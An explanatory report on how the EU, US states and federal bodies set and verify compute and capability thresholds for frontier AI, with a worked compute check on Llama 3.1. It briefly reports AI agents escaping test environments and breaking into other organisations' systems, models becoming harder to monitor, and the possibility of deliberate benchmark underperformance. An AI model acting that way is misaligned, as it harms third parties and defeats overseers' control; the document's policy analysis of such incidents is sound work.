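# How Governments Verify Compute and Capability Thresholds for Frontier AI

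## What thresholds trigger and what has to be verified

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023, several governments have singled them out for extra legal duties or for testing before release, using thresholds to decide which models are covered. Some thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to build a model, and others on what the finished model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into computer networks. A threshold is of little use unless a public authority can find out whether a model has passed it, and the company that built the model holds most of the information needed to do so.

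### The terms

A developer trains a model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numerical values, called parameters, until its outputs improve. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; chip speed would then be the car's speed.

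*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through an example using the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s with a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law, would take roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at their rated speed throughout.

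The EU and California count more operations towards their compute thresholds than some researchers recommended. Most computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first large run on general data, after which developers fine-tune the model with smaller rounds of training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent and developers repeat it so often that constant recounting would be a burden. However, an explanatory recital of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), as the law firm Orrick sets out in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An authority that checks a figure under either law therefore has to examine the later stages too.

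A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a test applies. A *capability threshold* is a level of demonstrated ability, such as skill in cyberattacks, that has the same effect. The *trigger* is the fact that brings the duty or test into force once someone establishes it, for example that a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A *determination* is an authority's formal finding that a model is above or below a threshold.

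### The main triggers

| Law or order | Threshold | What follows from crossing it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP, with a separate route based on capabilities | The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
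| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Published safety framework and transparency reports, incident reports; the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Large developers, by the same revenue test, must establish and publish safety protocols | Enacted and amended; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
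| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Developers had to notify the federal government, report how they protected the model and share safety-test results | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of cyber capability | The developer may give the federal government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Signed on 2 June 2026; participation is voluntary |

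Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", without the Commission having to test it. A model below that threshold can still fall under the same rules if technical evaluation shows such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far.

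That explanation is now out of date. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission can amend the threshold, but the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. This means more figures to verify, many of them for models that are no longer at the frontier. The application dates in the table come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

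California and New York now have nearly the same test. The law firm Davis Polk describes their compute thresholds, which both include later fine-tuning, as identical. New York originally used compute to define a "large" developer too, but according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A state authority therefore has to establish both training compute and revenue before the heaviest duties apply. Revenue is much easier to establish because companies already account for it.

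New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California's statute imposes publication duties (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). It also requires incident reports, protects whistleblowers and sets civil penalties that the state's Attorney General enforces (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Both statutes face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the US Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws (Mondaq, *Winter AI Wrap*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to win in court.

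At the federal level, the United States has moved from a compute threshold to a capability threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as Pistillo and colleagues record. The order also set a threshold for computing speed, which is easy to confuse with the one for training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the speed threshold as 10^20 operations per second for large computing clusters with fast internal networking. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

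Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides what level of cyber capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure and expressly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. The United Kingdom is not in the table because it has no statutory trigger of this kind.

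### Why compute comes first

Compute thresholds count arithmetic operations as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. These links are loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a crude proxy, but they defend using it largely for reasons of timing.

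A developer can calculate the training compute for a large run before it begins, because it settles the model's design, the amount of data, the chips and the budget well in advance. By contrast, Pistillo and colleagues conclude that one can reliably determine what a model can do only after training. A rule that depended on capability alone would therefore leave a developer spending money on training without knowing whether the law applied to it. Such a rule would also take effect too late for some duties, such as protecting the model from theft, which matters during training as well as afterwards.

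Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known benchmark (a standard set of test questions) while keeping most of its real ability, but if it cuts training compute while using the same methods, it gets a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and assuming what they call an optimistic rental price. The Commission's estimate for 10^25 is higher, in the tens of millions.

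They derive a two-stage system from this. Crossing the compute threshold should trigger duties that are relatively cheap and easy to reverse, such as notification, evaluation and risk assessment. The evaluation results should then determine which costlier safeguards the developer needs. They cite the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks. The user count serves to pick out platforms that deserve a closer look, though it does not establish that they do harm.

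A filter of this kind lets some dangerous models through. The California Legislature accepted in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by dropping the filter. But without a compute figure to sort models, the government has no automatic signal for which ones to test and relies on developers to come forward.

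### Three questions for the verifier

Verification in this field covers three separate tasks, and an authority can succeed at one and fail at another.

*Is the declared figure right?* When a developer reports a training run (a declared run) and gives a figure for its compute, the authority can ask for the underlying records and recalculate it. It rarely needs an exact answer. If a developer declares 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 20 per cent error changes nothing under any law in the table. If it declares 9 × 10^24, the same error could mean that the model is above the European threshold.

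The authority also has to find out whether anything is undeclared. It has no document to check for this, and even a perfect audit of every declared run would not reveal it. A developer might not have reported a whole run, or might have spread the training over several data centres so that no single operator sees the total. Pistillo and colleagues also cite the concern that companies could build several models below the threshold and combine their outputs.

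Someone has to test the model to verify whether it has a capability. A model that carries out a cyber attack in a test has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools. Pistillo and colleagues note that proving a capability is absent is far more difficult than showing that it exists.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on the two questions about compute, while Executive Order 14409 depends only on the one about capability. The EU AI Act depends on all three, since a model can come under its systemic-risk rules through either compute or capability.

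### Who knows what at the start

The developer starts out knowing far more than anyone else. It knows the model's design, the amount of data, the number of chips and how long they ran, and any runs it has chosen not to report. Economists call this an information asymmetry, in which one party knows facts that another needs but cannot observe. The developer's advantage is smaller for capability, because it has to test the model to discover its abilities, like anyone else, and can miss some of them.

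Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, hold a second set of records. Ansari lists the types of chip a customer used, the chip-hours, the network layout, the power draw and the data traffic, all of which providers already collect for billing and similar purposes. Multiplying chip-hours by chip speed gives an upper limit on the operations a customer could have performed. Heim and Koessler find this approach appealing in large part because a provider can supply the information without seeing the customer's data or model design. But each provider sees only its own machines, and a developer that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider that could supply these records.

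Three public bodies come up often in this subject. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

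Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical means of confirming them or of discovering undeclared runs. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These legal powers let the Commission ask for records, but they do not give it a way to measure compute independently of the developer.

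The government knows more than the developer about whether a model meets the threshold in Executive Order 14409. That threshold rests on a classified testing process, and officials share the resulting assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company may understand its own model thoroughly and still be unable to tell whether the NSA would count it as covered. This classified material is *privileged information*, meaning information that an evaluator holds and others may not see.

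Private evaluators, the companies and non-profits that test models or audit developers' claims, learn only what their contracts allow. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, but a serious audit or red-teaming (a deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave) requires *privileged access* to the model, its records or its staff. Pistillo and colleagues report that developers have been reluctant to grant this access.

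The public has the least information. European rules require providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and California's require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Outsiders have to estimate the rest. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost between $70 million and $290 million to develop. If an estimate of training compute had a similar fourfold range, the same model could fall on either side of a threshold.

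## Getting the information: notifications, orders and voluntary agreements

A public authority has to know that a model exists before it can check anything about it. The EU's AI Act relies on the "provider", the company that places a model on the EU market, to report its own models. *Article 52* of the Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold, or the day it becomes known that it will. Because developers plan the compute for a large training run in advance, this duty can arise before training starts.

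The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Article 52 does not require anyone to submit a calculation that gives a result below 10^25 FLOP, although results just under that threshold are the most worth checking.

### Models that nobody has notified

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that it has not been notified about, it may designate the model on its own initiative. Providers can contest a classification.

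The Commission can become aware of a model through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under the Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The second ground makes the panel a possible check on developers that don't report their models. An alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

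The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that they were all filled in August. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, and either uses its powers or closes the case (SpringLex (2025), a site that reproduces EU legislation).

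The panel cannot demand documents from a developer. With the support of a third of the panel, a member who leads one of its tasks can ask the Commission to demand them, but the AI Office may refuse if it sees a risk to data security or confidentiality. In practice, the experts would have to start from public information or from what others tell them.

Insiders and customers are the other sources of information. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own products. These businesses have a statutory right to complain about the model's provider. They are well placed to notice missing documentation but have no special knowledge of how much compute went into training.

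### Requests for documents

*Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires a company to keep, along with any additional information necessary to assess compliance. The wording seems broad enough to cover training logs and records of chip use. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false answer. A lawyer may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for what the lawyer sends.

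In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these informal talks are not enough. It had held such dialogues for a year before it could compel anyone.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission's text of *Article 101* applies the same ceiling to ignoring a request, refusing access to a model, and giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Christoph mistakenly gives a ceiling of 1 per cent for the first two. The difference matters for verification because a lower ceiling for concealment could make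 hiding a breach cheaper than admitting it.

The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and give the provider a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Articles 91 and 92 do not mention inspecting a developer's premises. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a power to carry out inspections and interview people, but for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as those built by the same company as the underlying model. For training compute, the Commission relies mainly on information the developer sends.

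### Access to the model itself

The AI Office can also test a model after consulting the board of national representatives. Under the Commission's text of *Article 92*, it may do so to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from models that already count as having systemic risk. The second ground does not obviously apply if the dispute is about whether a model belongs in that category. The Office would then have to treat the case as a possible breach by the provider or rely on an alert from the scientific panel, which allows the Commission to use its powers to assess the matter.

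Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface through which software sends queries to a model) and access to source code. The European Commission added much more detail in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may now ask for:

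- the model's weights, another name for its parameters;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions from its own servers and train the next version to pass them.

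The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. This could limit the choice of experts, because the field is small and the people who know how to test frontier models have often done so for the companies that build them.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law. It has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, the five years start when it ends. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a general maximum of ten years. If failing to notify counts as continuing conduct, a developer could not escape a fine by leaving a model undeclared until the period ran out.

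### What the Commission has used so far

The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which may be when the news became public. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had posted about enforcement on the weekend of 29 August.

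The requests came in two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their risk duties.

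The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking that a reply was optional. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system that the Office supervises directly, and risks a fine only if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. For models, however, Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

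In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The same outlet cites a Euronews report that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

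The Commission at first refused to name the recipients of its requests, but OpenAI and Anthropic were later identified among them (AWP, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions about the incidents (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

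In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. No Article 92 evaluation or fine had become public by then. The Commission is still building secure environments where it can test models itself (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

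The Commission has used its new powers to ask about safety practices and copyright. None of the questions reported so far concerns training compute, so it is not yet known whether the Commission would challenge a declared compute figure.

### Agreements in the United States and the United Kingdom

At the federal level, the United States obtains models by agreement. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, sets out the main terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release and do related research with the companies. Staff from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

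By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions matter because, if a model refuses dangerous requests, evaluators may not be able to tell how well it could carry them out.

The word "frequently" also suggests that developers do not always do this. NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for withholding a model and no duty to supply training records. A developer can also decline to sign an agreement, and Executive Order 14409 does not change that, since its window for early government access is voluntary too. The agreements are designed to test capabilities, so they would not by themselves give CAISI the evidence to recalculate a compute figure.

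State laws compel some disclosure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the Californian and New York statutes as they stood in January 2026. Both require large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York 72 hours, and both shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the quarterly duty covers only summaries, so a developer can withhold the underlying test data without breaching it. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking whether a summary is accurate.

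The UK AISI has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so a developer can refuse access or offer only a version with its safeguards on. The developer can also withhold its training records.

Yet the lack of legal powers has not kept the UK AISI from testing important models. In the months before the EU's powers took effect, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, while the UK AISI had already tested the model. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. At that stage the Commission, despite its detailed statute, depended on developers' goodwill as much as the UK AISI did, and received less of it from Anthropic.

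### Models that stay inside the company

All of these arrangements work better for a model that a company sells than for one it uses only internally. Customers use a released model, researchers test it and competitors study it, so a regulator can learn something about it even if the developer says nothing. An internal model produces no such evidence.

Kwon and Casper describe the legal difficulty as circular. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure and assesses compliance. For an internal model, jurisdiction depends on the model's training compute, its capabilities and how the company uses it, but the regulator may have no authority to demand that information until it has established jurisdiction.

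Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from covered developers. This power is strong on paper, but officials could use it only if they knew which developers were covered. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the duty to take part, and the department might never find out.

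Internal use carries high risks because companies often relax their safeguards for it. Staff may work with versions that comply with any request. Internal models may also have access to the company's code and the ability to launch training runs, which no outside customer would get.

It is unclear whether European law covers such models. An explanatory recital to the AI Act, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think this exclusion is narrower than it looks. The same recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's "own use". On this reading, a coding agent that a company's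 engineers use every day would be covered, but a prototype still being tested would not. No court has ruled on this question.

Even if the Act applies, Kwon and Casper expect the Commission to receive little information. The code of practice that most large developers have signed requires a detailed report on a model when the developer places it on the market. For a purely internal model, the main document is a high-level description of the company's safety processes. This expectation seems to conflict with their broader reading of the recital, because if an internal model counts as placed on the market, it should presumably need the detailed report too.

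*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers cases like those of summer 2026, when models under test attacked other companies' systems. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

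The official's position lets the Commission act only after something has gone wrong. It would not help the Commission learn of a powerful internal model that had caused no problems, or had caused problems no one had noticed.

This circularity is also less of a problem for some companies than for others. The Commission already knows about OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell models in Europe, and it can send them requests about their compliance, though it may have to argue about whether a particular question goes too far. The hardest case is a developer that has no model on the EU market or uses its most capable system only internally. Incident reports and whistleblowers may eventually expose it, but both depend on somebody inside the company noticing a problem and reporting it.

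### Registration as a remedy

Governments can require developers to identify themselves before anyone asks. New York does this through section 1428 of the RAISE Act, but California has no equivalent.

| Duty to come forward | Who and when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | The provider, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will | Models outside the Act's definition, such as prototypes used only for research |
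| New York RAISE Act, section 1428 | A large frontier developer, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, with renewal every two years | Which internal models the developer has and how capable they are; activity with no link to New York |
| California SB 53 | No registration; large developers must send in summaries of internal risk | Any covered developer that stays silent and that the state has not identified |

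New York's duty is better timed for internal models because it applies during development, whether or not a model is released. Officials can use the register to see which companies to question. But it doesn't list their models, so a developer could register properly and then train several powerful systems without the state ever learning of them. The European notification identifies a specific model, but only if the Act covers that model.

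The two approaches would work better together. A developer would register as a company and then notify the authority of each training run above a compute threshold, whether or not it planned to release the model. This would avoid arguments about when research becomes deployment. Kwon and Casper discuss a similar choice between rules based on what a system does and rules based on a measurable quantity such as compute. The measurable quantity is easier to verify, though compute is a crude proxy for risk.

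Registration would still depend on developers telling the truth. Its advantage is that failing to register is a simple breach, so an authority that later discovered an unregistered developer would not first have to prove how dangerous its model was.

### Compulsion and agreement compared

Voluntary agreements have so far produced information faster than enforcement has. CAISI and the UK AISI can test a model before release because the developer hands it over. The Commission sent its main questions about the July incidents in the autumn and was still assessing the answers in December. Some of this delay comes from starting a new enforcement system with few staff. Christoph cites a recommendation by the non-profit Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, compared with the 36 in the AI Office's evaluation unit in July 2026. Interim measures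 could be much quicker than a full investigation, but the Commission would need evidence of a likely breach to order them.

It is harder to say which approach produces more candid answers. A company that trusts an evaluator may volunteer a model without safeguards and explain its weaknesses, as developers have often done with CAISI. It may also leave out embarrassing information, and a voluntary agreement has no obvious penalty for that. The threat of a fine makes a false answer expensive, but it may also encourage companies to have lawyers review every reply and to disclose only what the question strictly requires.

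Mandatory reporting has not given the Commission a full picture either. Virkkunen said in November that companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Fines cannot make a developer disclose information it does not have. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other civil-society groups complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

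The law can reach developers that voluntary agreements miss. The European Commission applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. CAISI's agreements bind only the companies that signed them, and a developer that refuses to sign may be the one that most needs testing. The EU also rewards cooperation within its compulsory system. Developers that sign the code of practice can expect more trust, and Christoph notes that those that do not, most prominently Meta, can expect more, and more detailed, requests.

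The difference is greatest when a developer stops cooperating. CAISI or the UK AISI could still test a model after its public release, like any other customer, but could not insist on seeing the next one early or without its safeguards. The Commission could fine the developer and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Using those powers against American companies would have political consequences, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. A developer could respond by keeping its newest model out of Europe. That would keep an unverified product off the European market, but the Commission would lose its clearest legal basis for finding out what the model can do.

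## Checking a declared training-compute figure

When a developer notifies the European Commission of a model, it should state the training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it made the estimate. This format comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

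An inspector can recalculate the figure from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two methods use different records, so comparing the results can reveal a mistake or a false statement in one set of records.

### Calculating from the model's design

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it first makes a prediction for each token, a step known as the forward pass. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this costs two operations per parameter per token. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or four more operations. The total is six, which gives the usual formula:

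training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into groups ("experts") and passes each token through only a few of them, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. Counting all 400 billion parameters would wrongly put the model well above the threshold, at 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

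The formula also leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others in a text, which grows with the length of the text. The effect is usually small. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the simple formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The detailed result was only 6 per cent higher. They advise using a longer formula if most of the training texts exceed 100,000 tokens.

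### Calculating from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second listed on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 per cent for most language-model training, because chips spend time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. If the number or type of chips changes during a run, the inspector can calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

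A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, can do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. A developer that trained in 8-bit format but used the 16-bit speed in its calculation would report about half the true figure. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format.

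That rule matters for experimental designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with simpler operations on one-bit values. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the first formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. But they derive this number from energy savings, which don't reduce the number of operations, and the Commission's rule does not allow such a discount.

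They recommend that regulators mainly use the chip-based method. It is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a developer's trade secrets. But it can't show what the chips were doing, and it misses computation on another company's hardware, such as when a rival's model generates training data that the developer buys through an API.

### A worked example

Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024 and is no longer a frontier model, but Meta published enough data to try both methods. All 405 billion of the model's parameters are active for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper.

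Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time in its model card, a fact sheet released with the model. At their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second each, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. The two methods agree if the chips averaged about 35 per cent of that peak, which is well within the normal range. The reported hours are also plausible. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, which would take about 78 days to accumulate that many hours, and training runs of this kind usually take two to four months.

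Meta reported a somewhat higher utilisation, of 38 to 43 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the simple formula. With the more detailed figure of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, utilisation rises to 37 per cent. The rest could have several causes:

- Meta's range describes particular set-ups of the cluster, so it may not be the average for the whole run.
- The hours may include time when the chips were reserved but not training, for example while engineers restarted a job or saved a copy of the model.
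- The hours may also cover work outside the main run, such as fine-tuning or tests.

Hardware failures probably explain little of the lost utilisation in the Llama run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours cut utilisation by only about 1 per cent. It is not clear from the public data which of the other causes matter most, but it should be clear from Meta's own logs.

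The gap doesn't affect whether the model exceeds the European threshold. Even if the chips had averaged 43 per cent of peak speed for every recorded hour, the total would be 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and both figures are several times the limit. Utilisation matters more for the American threshold of 10^26, because the chips' theoretical maximum of 1.1 × 10^26 is just above it. To reach 10^26, the chips would have had to run at 91 per cent of peak speed, far above what developers achieve. An inspector who had only the chip-hours could therefore conclude that the model was below the American threshold.

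### How much agreement between the methods proves

Developers often measure utilisation by counting the tokens the model processes per second and converting that into operations using the model's design. If a developer uses this figure in the chip-based formula, the two methods will agree automatically, because both are calculated from the same token count and model design. An inspector who accepts the developer's utilisation figure has therefore not independently checked the declared compute.

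A safer check confirms the chip-hours separately and treats utilisation as a range. For Llama, utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent would mean between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This check would catch a developer that declared 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but would miss one that left out a third of its training tokens, because its declared figure would still imply a plausible utilisation of 23 per cent.

Honest estimates also differ depending on the method. Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 published models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The Commission did not adopt this proposal and lets developers choose their method, so an inspector who wants a second estimate has to ask for the extra data.

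The same study treats a more than tenfold gap between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This seems too lenient near a threshold, where a developer would only need to understate its figure slightly to escape the extra duties. A twofold gap, say, would be a good reason to ask for the underlying records, even though it would not show that anyone had lied.

### What the Commission counts

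Both formulas give a figure for one piece of training, but the inspector still has to decide which pieces belong in the total. The European Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It gives the following examples.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters | Yes |
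| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the "parent" model in distillation, where a model learns from another model's outputs | No |
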